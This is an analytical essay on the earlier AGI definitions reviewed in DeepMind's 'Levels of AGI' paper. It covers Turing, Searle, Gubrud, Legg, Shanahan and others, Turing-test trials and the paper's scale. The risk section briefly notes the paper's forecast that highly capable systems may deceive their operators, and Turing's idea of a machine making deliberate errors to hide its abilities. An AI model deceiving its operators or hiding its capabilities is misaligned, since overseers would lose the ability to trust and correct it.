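# The nine earlier definitions of AGI reviewed in Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" paper

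## The paper, its nine definitions and its six principles

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system about as capable as a human at most tasks. The word "general" distinguishes it from narrow AI, which does one kind of thing. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins better than any scientist and has no other use. Several AI companies have declared AGI their goal, and governments and investors are planning for it, but they do not agree on what would count as AGI. The usual definition leaves open whether "most tasks" includes manual work and whether "a human" means an average person or a specialist. Some philosophers hold that no level of performance is enough unless the system has a mind.

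In November 2023, eight researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, published *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), in which they tried to make AGI something people could test or measure. They guessed that a hundred AI experts would give a hundred related but different definitions of the term. Those differences had mattered little while AGI was a subject for philosophers. But by 2023 some researchers reported "sparks" of it in OpenAI's language model GPT-4, and others thought it had already arrived. People now needed a shared definition to compare models, assess their risks, write regulations or check forecasts.

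The paper moves from cases to principles to levels. Its second section reviews nine earlier definitions in nine numbered case studies, and its third draws out six principles that any definition should meet. A scale of levels follows, which the authors designed to fit the principles, and then a discussion of testing and risk. These are the nine, in the paper's order:

| | Definition | Author and year | In a few words |
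|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turing test | Alan Turing, mathematician, 1950 | A machine passes if people cannot tell it from a human in written conversation |
| 2 | Strong AI | John Searle, philosopher, 1980 | A suitably programmed computer really has a mind |
| 3 | Analogies to the brain | Mark Gubrud, writer on military technology, 1997 | AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed |
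| 4 | Human-level cognitive tasks | Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind, 2008; Ben Goertzel, AI researcher, 2014 | A machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can |
| 5 | Ability to learn tasks | Murray Shanahan, AI researcher, 2015 | AI that can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human |
| 6 | Economically valuable work | OpenAI, 2018 | Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most such work |
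| 7 | Flexible and general intelligence, with the "Coffee Test" | Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist, 2022 | As resourceful and reliable as a human; one test is making coffee in a strange kitchen |
| 8 | Artificial capable intelligence (ACI) | Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of DeepMind, 2023 | AI that carries out complex, many-step tasks in the world with little oversight |
| 9 | Current language models as generalists | Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, AI researchers, 2023 | The leading chatbots of 2023 already qualify |

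### How the nine came to be chosen

Morris and colleagues call their nine definitions "prominent" and give no other reason for choosing them. Many others were available. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a study of how to judge rival definitions of AGI, cites a 2007 collection of more than seventy definitions of intelligence. Two authors on the list, Turing and Searle, did not set out to define AGI, since they wrote before the term came into use.

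The most conspicuous absence is AI researcher François Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns skills it was not prepared for. On that view, a machine that has memorized the answers to every exam has shown very little intelligence. Morris and colleagues cite Chollet only when they discuss tests, as a reference for the ability to learn new skills. A case study would have been useful because his definition fits their scale badly. The scale uses percentiles, which measure how well a system performs but not how much practice it needed. "High-level machine intelligence", the term researchers use when they survey AI experts for forecasts, is also missing. It is achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

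Several of the nine definitions come from the authors or people close to them. Legg, one of the eight authors, is also the subject of case study 4. The acknowledgements thank Shanahan and Agüera y Arcas for helpful discussions, and Suleyman founded DeepMind with Legg and Demis Hassabis. These ties don't prove favouritism, and people who build AI are an obvious source of definitions, but the authors were partly reviewing their own circle's work.

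### The principles and the levels

The six principles, in one line each:

1. Capabilities, not processes: judge a system by what it can do, whatever goes on inside it.
2. Generality and performance: measure how many tasks a system can do separately from how well it does them.
3. Cognitive and metacognitive tasks: require mental work, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical work.
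4. Potential, not deployment: it is enough that a system could do the work, even if nobody has put it to use.
5. Ecological validity: test on tasks that resemble the real ones people value.
6. The path to AGI, not a single endpoint: define stages along the way.

By the authors' own account, Principles 2 and 6 gave the scale its shape, while the other four bear on how to test a system against it. The scale is a grid. One side separates narrow systems from general ones, and the other grades performance in five steps above a Level 0 for no AI at all. Morris and colleagues also say where some of the older definitions would fall:

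| Level | Performance required | Older definitions at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig |
| 2 Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Legg, Shanahan, Suleyman |
| 3 Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | |
| 4 Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | OpenAI |
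| 5 Superhuman | Better than all humans | |

"Skilled" here means having the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system must reach a level's standard on most cognitive tasks to be rated at that level, and it may do better on some. Morris and colleagues judged that the chatbots of September 2023, including ChatGPT and Google's Bard, were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. They therefore classed these chatbots as "Emerging AGI". They rated AlphaFold as Superhuman, but as a narrow system.

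"Levels of AGI" places older definitions on its scale in a couple of sentences, with almost no argument. The placement of OpenAI's is the most doubtful. Its charter refers to outperforming "humans" at most economically valuable work but doesn't specify which humans. Aguilera Briones notes that the charter implies a comparison with workers in each occupation but leaves the percentile, cost and quality open. A system better than the median worker, which would be rated Competent, might satisfy the charter's wording. Morris and colleagues supplied the 99th percentile themselves. They are more tentative about Competent, which they call probably the best catch-all for many existing definitions, including Legg's. They don't place Turing's, Searle's, Gubrud's or Marcus's definitions on the scale.

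### A path, not a single endpoint

Principle 6 is modeled on the scale of driving automation published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. The scale runs from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. Morris and colleagues credit it with clarifying discussion of policy and progress, and hope that levels of AGI will do the same. Each level of AGI should in time have its own tests, list of risks and suitable ways for people and machines to work together.

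"Levels of AGI" links different risks to different levels, which shows why stages might help. Below the Expert level, most of the expected harm comes from what people do with AI, whether through malice or accident. At Expert, the paper predicts large-scale job loss. At Virtuoso and Superhuman, the concerns begin to include systems that deceive their operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal. A government that defined AGI as one of the top levels and prepared only for its arrival would be too late to prepare for misuse and job loss.

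None of the nine case studies argues for Principle 6. The reviews criticize the older definitions on various grounds, but not for lacking stages. The cases support the principle only once the scale exists. Five of the definitions then fall on three different levels, which suggests that people who disagree over whether AGI has arrived often have different thresholds in mind. That is a decent reason to want a scale with more than one level, though it depends on the placements being right.

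The comparison with driving is also looser than it looks. SAE's levels grade how driver and car divide the work of steering, watching the road and taking over when something goes wrong, whereas the levels of AGI rank machines against people. Morris and colleagues concede in a footnote that a fully self-driving car, at the top of SAE's scale, might arguably reach only Virtuoso on the AGI scale. The paper's second scale, the six "Levels of Autonomy", is closer to SAE's because it covers the division of labour. It runs from "No AI" through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to a fully autonomous agent.

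The name "Emerging AGI" is also ambiguous, because it can mean an early form of AGI or something on its way to becoming AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could read it as agreement that AGI is here, and a sceptic could read it as a polite denial. If "Competent" is what most people have always meant by AGI, the old argument about the endpoint continues as an argument about whether some system is Competent yet.

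### Judging the levels, and revising them

Settling that argument would take a test, and the paper does not include one. Morris and colleagues describe what a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) should look like but leave a wider group to build it. They also leave open which tasks belong in it and how many a system must pass. In the main text they ask for "the majority" of the benchmark, but in a footnote they expect the requirement to be "a very high percentage", though probably not all of it. A system that passed 60% of the tasks at the Competent standard would be Competent AGI by the main text's wording but not by the footnote's. In May 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a paper with a corresponding author at Google, still described the levels as "a first step". It proposes a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match, which helps to settle what to test.

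Aguilera Briones reaches a similar verdict from outside the company. The study grades several kinds of definition as low, partial or high on five criteria, to assess whether independent judges could use them to decide in public if a system is AGI. The levels score high on generality, which is built into the grid, and on autonomy, because "Levels of AGI" states exactly what part autonomy plays. They score only partial on whether anyone can run the test, how precisely they specify the human comparison, and whether the standard will keep its meaning over time. Chollet's approach scores better on the test and the comparison, as does a 2025 proposal to give AI systems adapted versions of human psychological tests.

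One of these marks is poorly justified. Aguilera Briones says that the mapping from percentiles to levels remains open, but "Levels of AGI" attaches a percentile to each of the three middle levels. The unresolved question is who counts as skilled at each task. The grades are also the work of a single person, and Aguilera Briones acknowledges that other evaluators have yet to try the method. Aguilera Briones also concedes that a definition meant only to provide a common vocabulary can be vaguer than one meant to decide whether a system qualifies. A common language is the first aim Morris and colleagues state, but they also hope to serve policymakers, and a regulation that depends on the term AGI needs a definition that can settle which systems qualify.

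The assessment also covers who controls the definition. A frontier laboratory wrote the levels, and it has an interest in their adoption and in how its own systems are rated. Nobody beyond the authors is responsible for certifying that a system has reached a level, and there is no way to appeal. The authors can revise the levels but have disclosed no procedure for doing so. Aguilera Briones adds that none of this is evidence that they placed the 2023 chatbots at Emerging for strategic reasons.

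"Levels of AGI" has gone through several versions. The first is dated 4 November 2023. The second, from 5 January 2024, added references and minor clarifications in response to feedback, and two more followed in May and June. In July 2024 Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) published the work as *Position* in the proceedings of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. It appeared as a position paper, a format for arguing a viewpoint. The January abstract included the hope that the levels would be useful in the same way as the levels of autonomous driving. The ICML abstract drops that comparison but keeps the phrase "common language".

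A further revision, in September 2025, renamed the Virtuoso level "Exceptional" and recorded the change in a footnote. In this version, the title of Principle 3 also includes the words "but not Physical". In January 2024 the title was "Cognitive and Metacognitive Tasks", and the exclusion of physical work appeared in the paper's conclusion as a parenthesis, "(rather than physical)". The new title is blunter than the explanation under the old one, according to which physical skills make a system more general but are not required for AGI. The revision did not change the placement of AI systems, which is still dated September 2023.

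## Definitions by imitation, mind and brain: Turing, Searle and Gubrud

Principle 1, which is to define AGI by capabilities rather than processes, comes from the first three case studies. Morris and colleagues fault the Turing test because people are easy to fool, and they fault strong AI and Gubrud's definition for depending on the machine's internal processes. The principle is mostly sound, but these cases don't support it in the way the paper describes. Turing's test already ignores internal processes. Searle described strong AI in order to attack it. Gubrud wrote, in the sentence after the one the paper quotes, that AGI need not be modelled on the brain.

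### Turing's imitation game

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" He argued that if the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", an opinion poll could settle it. He considered that absurd, so he replaced the question with a game.

In Turing's imitation game, a man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and sends them typed questions. The interrogator has to work out which is the woman. The woman tries to help, and the man tries to mislead. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in his paper, the machine plays against a man. In the usual modern version, the interrogator has to say which of the two players is human.

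Because the game is played by typing, the interrogator cannot judge by looks or voice, but can ask about almost any subject. Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum. The sample answer to the sum comes after thirty seconds and is wrong by 100. The error was probably intentional, because he later explains that a machine playing well would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes so that its accuracy did not give it away. He admitted that the game might be unfair to a machine that thought very differently from a human, but saw no need to worry about this if a machine could play well anyway. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

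Turing also answered the objection from consciousness. Professor Jefferson had argued in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that nobody could be sure other people think by that standard, so we adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He agreed that consciousness was mysterious but did not think the mystery had to be solved before his question could be answered.

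Morris and colleagues argue that the Turing test cannot serve as a benchmark for AGI because in practice it often shows how easily people are fooled, and because modern language models already pass some versions of it. Later trials have confirmed the second point. The main evidence comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), whose results first appeared in 2025. Jones and Bergen note that in three-party trials with older language models, interrogators had identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

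Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. Each interrogator chatted for up to five minutes with a person and a machine on a split screen, and then chose which was human. Some models received only brief instructions to pass as human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The trial included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were paying attention. Jones and Bergen then ran a 15-minute version with 205 online participants, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human. Guessing would give 50%.

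| Machine | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | |
| GPT-5 with persona | | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | |

In a more recent trial, *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) predicted that judges would identify a model writing in Finnish, because models have relatively little Finnish text to learn from and the language has a wide gap between formal and everyday speech. They ran 36 games with ChatGPT 5.2 in May 2026. The games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. The judges' final verdicts were right 17 times and wrong 16 times, with 3 undecided. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, giving that reason for 23 verdicts on single exchanges, of which only 2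 were correct.

Thirty-six games are too few to rule out a modest advantage for the judges, and the researchers told the model how long the human's answer was so that it could match the length. Whether a model passes also depends on the group in which it is tested. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which a model used the slang and got the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear. Still, the Finnish result weakens one reservation about the American results. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so, since they needed the researchers to give them a persona. Segersven and Henttonen instead described the experiment to the model and asked it to write the prompt, and it came up with a young Finn who forgets details, leaves sentences unfinished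 and avoids lists.

The complaint about fooling people is only partly right. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be the human, in a few cases because they thought no AI would be so rude, but interrogators rejected it about three times out of four. A machine in the three-party game also has to seem more human than an actual person does, which is harder than seeming human on its own.

The Turing test's main problem is that it measures the wrong capability. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games and made small talk in 61%. A witness's ignorance of something was one of the better clues that the witness was human. Jones and Bergen suggest that the game measures humanlikeness more than intelligence. GPT-5, for example, passed their 15-minute test, yet Fortune (2026) reports that it scored only 57% on a set of AGI measures that Dan Hendrycks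 of the Center for AI Safety, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues built on a standard model of human cognition. Expert interrogators with several hours and a reward for being right might make the game a better test of general ability, but they would still have to treat unusually good arithmetic as evidence that a witness was a machine.

None of this counts against defining AGI by processes, because the Turing test does not examine processes. The interrogator sees only typed answers, and Turing said he wanted to admit machines whose builders could not explain how they worked. His test fully satisfies Principle 1. Morris and colleagues partly acknowledge this by agreeing with Turing that whether a machine can think is a separate question from what it can do. However, they call the first question interesting, while Turing called it "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

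### Searle's Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, thought the question of whether machines can think was meaningful but that the imitation game could not answer it. He distinguished weak AI, the view that computers are a useful tool for studying the mind, from strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and that its program also explains how people understand them. He had no objection to weak AI and wrote the paper to argue against strong AI.

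His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. Suppose a man in a restaurant receives a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, a person will say no, although the story never mentions it, and programs of Schank's kind could do the same. Searle wanted to show that they did so without understanding anything. His argument runs as follows:

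1. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing. A set of rules in English tells him which symbols to hand out in response to which others, going only by their shapes.
2. Unknown to him, one batch is a story and another is a list of questions about it. The symbols he hands out are the answers.
3. The rules are so good, and he follows them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native speaker.
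4. He still does not understand a word of Chinese.
5. He has done everything a computer does when it runs a program. Running a program, whichever program it is, is therefore not enough for understanding.

Critics usually attack the last step. According to what Searle calls the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that includes the rules and the paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese. This answer is less decisive than Searle makes it sound, because it assumes that if something in the man understood Chinese, the man would too, and a defender of the systems reply denies that. Searle finds this response absurd, but he concedes that many believers in strong AI will say something like it.

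Other critics proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle replies that this would only give the man more symbols, and he would not know that some of them came from a camera. Turing had argued that we judge other people's minds by their behaviour. Searle answers that the issue is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we find out that they do. He accepts that a machine could think, since brains are machines in his view and an artificial one with the same causal powers would think too, but he denies that a program alone could be enough.

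Case study 2 leaves out almost all of this. Morris and colleagues write that Searle "mused" that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind, but do not mention that he went on to argue the opposite. They also treat strong AI as a kind of system that might be "one path to achieving AGI", when in Searle's paper it is a thesis about what programs can do. Their heading is "Systems Possessing Consciousness", but the passage they quote is about understanding and "other cognitive states". Searle's subject is intentionality, the property of being about something, which beliefs and desires have. He mentions consciousness only in passing, and in his own example it is not enough for understanding, since the man in the room is conscious throughout but does not understand Chinese.

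"Levels of AGI" concludes that a definition based on strong AI would be impractical because scientists do not agree on how to tell whether a machine is conscious. In support, it cites a 2023 report by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, who drew up a checklist of indicators from scientific theories of consciousness. The September 2025 revision cites nothing newer on the point. The checklist would not have satisfied Searle, because Butlin, Long and colleagues took it as a working assumption that the right computations are enough for consciousness. Searle denied that a program could by itself produce understanding, pain or any other mental state.

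The practical objection is stronger against understanding, Searle's real subject. The room's answers are perfect, so no examination, however long, could reveal that nobody inside understands Chinese. Anyone who made understanding in this sense a condition of AGI would have to ignore every test result and settle a philosophical dispute first.

The thought experiment also gives Morris and colleagues a better argument than the one they use. Searle concludes that a system can "have human capacities in some realm without having any intentionality at all". If he is right, a machine could do all the work of a person without understanding any of it. It would put the same people out of work and be just as dangerous if misused as a machine that did understand. Regulators would need a term that covers such a machine, but a definition of AGI that required a mind would exclude it.

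### Gubrud and the first "artificial general intelligence"

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), written several years before Legg and Goertzel popularized the term among computer scientists. Gubrud was mainly worried about machines that could build copies of themselves from molecules, and so produce weapons at enormous speed. He argued that advanced AI could produce the same dangers by itself. Arms races have always been limited because soldiers and engineers get tired, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to fight, but a military that could replace their brains would not have these limits.

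Gubrud defines AGI as systems that rival or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Morris and colleagues quote the full definition but focus on the first criterion, which they read as emphasizing brain-like processes. They reply that today's language models succeed without learning as humans do, which suggests that AGI does not have to work like a brain.

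Gubrud would have agreed. His next sentence says that such systems may be modelled on the human brain but need not be, and that "they do not have to be 'conscious'" or have any other ability irrelevant to their use. What matters to him is that they can replace human brains in tasks such as running a factory, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. He later predicts that AI will probably be "only roughly anthropomorphic". The review leaves out the sentence that follows its quotation, and corrects him for a view he had rejected there.

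The misreading is partly understandable, because complexity and speed are properties of the machinery. On a strict reading, a simple, slow system that did everything a person can do would fail the definition. But requiring a machine to match the brain in complexity is very different from requiring it to work like a brain, and Gubrud's next two sentences make clear which part of the definition he cared about. Gubrud, who was the first to define AGI, had stated most of Principle 1 some 26 years before "Levels of AGI", so Case study 3 should have cited him in support of it.

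### The argument for Principle 1

Morris and colleagues spread their reasons for the principle over the case studies and a short paragraph of their own. Put together, they make an argument with four premises:

1. People need a definition of AGI mainly to compare systems, assess risks and foresee effects on society.
2. Those effects depend on what a system can do.
3. What a system can do is much easier to measure than whether it thinks or is conscious.
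4. No particular inner process has turned out to be necessary, since language models do well without learning as humans do.

"Levels of AGI" concludes that AGI need not think or understand in a human-like way, be conscious or have feelings. It adds that most of the existing definitions already concern what an AGI can accomplish. Given Gubrud's next sentence, the only clear exception among the nine is strong AI, which Searle never proposed as a definition of AGI. So nobody on the list argues against Principle 1.

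The argument against requiring consciousness is convincing for comparing products or writing safety rules, but its first premise limits the conclusion. Someone who wanted to know whether it is wrong to mistreat a machine would care a great deal about whether it has feelings, and a definition based on capabilities would not help them.

It is weaker against more ordinary inner workings, which Morris and colleagues also call "process". A child who has memorized the multiplication table up to twelve and a child who has learned how to multiply get the same marks until somebody asks for 13 times 14. How a system reaches its answers can therefore affect whether it will succeed at tasks that nobody has yet given it, and an AGI has to succeed at many of those. Jones and Bergen note that researchers suspect that high scores on standard AI benchmarks reflect memorization or shortcuts. Chollet's definition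 of intelligence is meant to address the same problem.

A defender of Principle 1 can reply that success on new tasks is itself a capability, so testers can simply use new tasks. Turing similarly compared his game to an oral examination, in which follow-up questions show whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". New tasks do expose a system that relies on a fixed list of memorized answers. But testers can try only a small sample of the tasks a general system might meet, and they have to extrapolate to the rest. Knowing how the system works would make that extrapolation safer.

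Morris and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote. They say that research on interpretability, which studies what happens inside a trained model, may one day make it possible to measure processes, and that such measures "may be relevant to future definitions of AGI". If so, part of their case for Principle 1 rests on the limits of current tools, which is not how the main text presents it. They did not need to concede so much, because a system's internal processes can be good evidence that it will handle unfamiliar work even if AGI is still defined only by the work a system can do.

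## Definitions by range of tasks: Legg and Goertzel, Shanahan, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig

Defining AGI by what a system can do leaves open which tasks it must do and how well. The definitions in case studies 4, 5 and 9 focus mainly on the range of tasks. A machine qualifies if it can do, or learn to do, about as many kinds of task as a person. These definitions are most relevant to Principle 2, which calls for measuring generality and performance separately, and Principle 3, which requires the ability to learn but not a body.

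### Legg and Goertzel: what people can typically do

Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful, broadly capable AI. Its provisional title was "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it but liked the alternatives less. He learned of Gubrud's 1997 paper only years later. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which Legg co-authored, dates the suggestion to 2001.

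According to Morris and colleagues' case study 4, Legg and Goertzel described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. They cite, among other works, Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008). Its preface mentions AGI as a name used by a community interested in general-purpose AI, but the term Legg defines is intelligence. After comparing psychologists' definitions, he settled on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This sets no threshold and does not mention people. Legg wanted a measure that would also work for dogs, flies and robots. The definition in Goertzel and Pennachin's book, which *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* quotes, requires some self-understanding and self-control and the ability to solve new problems. It doesn't mention people either, so the comparison with people in case study 4 comes from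 neither text.

Morris and colleagues object that the definition leaves open "what tasks?" and "which people?". Most adults can plan a trip but few can draft a contract, so a list of what people "typically" do might leave out nearly all professional work. If the list does include contracts, it is unclear whether the machine must match the average adult, who would draft one badly, or the average lawyer.

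Morris and colleagues' own scale compares the machine with adults who have the relevant skill. If the tasks were professional ones, probably no human being would rate as Competent, because the median lawyer is rarely also a median programmer and a median translator. Yet they call Competent the best match for Legg's definition. That is plausible only if the tasks are everyday ones that nearly every adult has the skill to do.

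### Shanahan: learning, and whether AGI needs a body

In his 2015 book *The Technological Singularity*, Shanahan described AGI as AI that is not specialized for particular tasks but can learn to perform as broad a range of them as a human. Morris and colleagues approve of the emphasis on learning and raise no objection. They do not discuss how much this definition differs from Legg and Goertzel's (case study 4). A new machine that could do nothing yet but could be taught anything would meet only Shanahan's definition, while a machine that already did everything people do but could learn nothing more would meet only Legg and Goertzel's.

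Legg had discussed the same difference in his thesis, where he asks whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. He reasons that solving a hard problem at once can come from experience, while solving it eventually may only require trying a vast number of answers. Intelligence therefore seems to be the ability to learn as quickly as the problem allows.

Morris and colleagues require a system to be able to learn because nobody can prepare it in advance for every use people might find for it. They also want it to ask for help when it needs to, which requires estimating how well it is likely to do. They call both abilities metacognitive, which is an odd label for learning because metacognition usually means knowledge of one's own thinking. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* lists learning and metacognition separately.

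The vagueness about what counts as learning is a bigger problem than the label, which does little harm. A chatbot can pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's message without keeping the skill for later conversations. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* says that a robust system should also retain what it learns. The heading of the "general" column in Morris and colleagues' grid includes learning new skills, but they placed the 2023 chatbots in that column without saying which kind of learning they meant.

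Their reasons for not requiring a body are weak. They note that most definitions leave out physical tasks and that robotics lags behind other AI, but a task doesn't become irrelevant to general intelligence because machines are bad at it. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) give a better reason in their *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They point out that the physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and that this made him no less intelligent.

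A counterargument is that a system may need a body to learn how the world works. Morris and colleagues accept that this may be true, citing earlier work by Shanahan. But this argument is about how to build an AGI, and a system that learned the same things from text and video would do the tasks just as well.

Readers of *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daily Nous' report on the commentary for a philosophical audience, raised objections that are harder to answer. Will Conner replied that Hawking did have a body, and that embodiment provides the environmental feedback to which an intelligent being adapts. Daniel Story noted that Chen and colleagues define AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. If controlling one's movements is a cognitive ability, they can't dismiss it as a human peculiarity.

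*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* gives Story some support, because its list of cognitive abilities includes motor control of "a body or robotic actuators". This seems to conflict with the words "but not Physical" in the title of Principle 3. There is still a reason to leave bodies out, since the same AI might control a clumsy robot or a nimble one, and testers may want to assess the AI alone. But the word "cognitive" is not enough to separate cognitive tasks from physical ones, because some physical work, such as driving through traffic, is difficult mostly because of the perception and prediction it requires.

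### Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: AGI is already here

The ninth definition appeared in October 2023, a few weeks before "Levels of AGI". Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, argued that the leading language models were already general in five ways:

- Topics: they can discuss anything people have written about online.
- Tasks: they answer questions, summarize, translate, write stories and much else.
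- Modalities: many handle images as well as text, and some handle sound or control robots.
- Languages: they converse in dozens and translate between them.
- Instructability: they can take on a new task from a description or a few examples.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared ChatGPT and its rivals with the ENIAC of 1945, now recognized as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Later machines far surpassed ENIAC in speed, memory and reliability, but unlike its predecessors, it could be programmed for many different purposes. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expect today's models to have the same place in history.

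The comparison between language models and computers is weaker than it looks, because an engineer can tell from a computer's design that it will run any program that fits in its memory, however slowly. A language model's generality has to be established by testing it on one task after another, since nobody can tell from its design even whether it will multiply correctly.

In a related criticism, Morris and colleagues agree that generality is crucial but say that it must be paired with a measure of performance, because a model that writes code or does mathematics unreliably does not yet do them well enough. This was a reasonable criticism of the 2023 models, but it describes the essay unfairly. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig say that the models "perform competently" at nearly any measurable task that a person can do in words. They also want a "multidimensional scorecard" instead of a single yes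 or no, which is close to what Morris and colleagues later built.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig disagreed with Morris and colleagues about what the chatbots could do and about how high the standard for AGI should be. They thought the chatbots competent at almost all language tasks, while Morris and colleagues thought them competent at a few. Morris and colleagues placed the essay's definition at Emerging based on their own opinion of the chatbots, but the essay's account of them would put it at Competent. That account was generous. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig concede that the models invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes, and reply that removing every flaw would take a superintelligence, although most competent clerks avoid these two.

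In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis called the essay "an epic act of goal-post shifting". They wrote that the models could not reliably count, multiply five-digit numbers or follow the rules of chess. They also denied that unexpected usefulness amounts to general intelligence, noting that nobody calls graphics chips AGI, even though the chips were developed for video games and turned out to be good for training AI. They report that when they asked Legg on X, he agreed that the essay had lowered the bar.

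Chatbots have improved greatly since then, and in February 2026 Chen and colleagues renewed the claim on better evidence. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they look for breadth across many domains and depth within each, the same two measures as in Principle 2. They set out three tiers of evidence. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation, the middle includes gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They find the leading models have reached the first two, and they don't think general intelligence requires the third, which few humans reach.

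Their main argument is that we should judge models by the standard we apply to people, whom we credit with general intelligence on much weaker evidence and without expecting them to master every field. They argue that false statements shouldn't disqualify models either, since people also confidently assert false memories. One commenter at Daily Nous answered that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her own answers are likely to be wrong, whereas a language model's errors are unpredictable. If that is right, the models lack one of the abilities Principle 3 requires, however many questions they answer correctly.

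The commentary also says that a model is no less intelligent for needing far more examples than a child, because a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took one year. The two masters do play equally well, but the comparison will not persuade anyone who thinks, as Legg did in 2008 and Chollet did in 2019, that quick learning is a large part of intelligence.

Chen and colleagues compare a model with one person, while Morris and colleagues compare it with people skilled at each task. A system could therefore have general intelligence by Chen and colleagues' standard and still fall short of Morris and colleagues' Competent level.

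### How many tasks are enough?

Principle 2 is sound, but the cases support it unevenly. Morris and colleagues say that all nine definitions emphasize generality to some degree and that some leave out performance. But Strong AI does not require generality, since a program that truly understood restaurant stories and nothing else would satisfy Searle's thesis. Morris and colleagues also criticize Agüera y Arcas and Norvig for leaving out performance, though it is Shanahan's definition that sets no standard of performance, while theirs does. Case study 4 omits that Goertzel had formally distinguished the "generality" of an intelligence from its "degree" in a paper for a 2010 conference, which supports the principle.

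Separating the two measures is easier than combining them into one rating. Suppose a tester gives an invented system ten tasks and records how it ranks among skilled adults on each:

| Task | Percentile | Level on this task |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a contract | 99 | Virtuoso |
| Writing a program | 97 | Expert |
| Proving a theorem | 95 | Expert |
| Summarizing a long report | 94 | Expert |
| Diagnosing an illness from case notes | 92 | Expert |
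| Preparing a tax return | 91 | Expert |
| Tutoring a child | 70 | Competent |
| Planning a complicated journey | 55 | Competent |
| Learning a game and remembering it a week later | 30 | Emerging |
| Knowing when to ask for help | 20 | Emerging |

The system reaches the Expert standard on six tasks and the Competent standard on eight. Its overall rating depends on how many it has to pass:

| Tasks it must pass | Overall rating |
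|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | Expert AGI |
| 7 or 8 of 10 | Competent AGI |
| 9 or 10 of 10 | Emerging AGI |

Morris and colleagues use two phrases for the share of tasks required. Under "the majority", this system would be an Expert AGI, and under "very high percentage", it would probably be an Emerging one. They expect job loss at the Expert level, so a government preparing for it would act differently depending on which phrase it followed. They don't specify the share because they consider it an open research question, and because people are generally intelligent without being good at everything.

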